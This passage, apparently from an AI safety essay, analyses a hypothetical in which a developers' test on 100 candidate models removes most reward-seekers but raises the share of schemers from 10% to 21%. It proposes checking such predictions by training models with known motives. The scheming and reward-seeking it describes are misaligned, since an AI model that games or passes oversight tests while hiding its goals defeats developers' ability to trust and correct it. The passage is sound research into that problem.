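In other cases, we would miss the danger if we looked at only one level. In the earlier example of 100 candidate models, the developers' test removed most of the reward-seekers but raised the share of schemers from 10% to 21%. To predict that, we have to combine accounts of which motives training produces and how models with each motive behave in the test, then calculate which models survive. The extra assumptions are worth making here because the combined prediction differs from any one theory's prediction, and developers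 could check it by training models to have known motives and putting them through the test.
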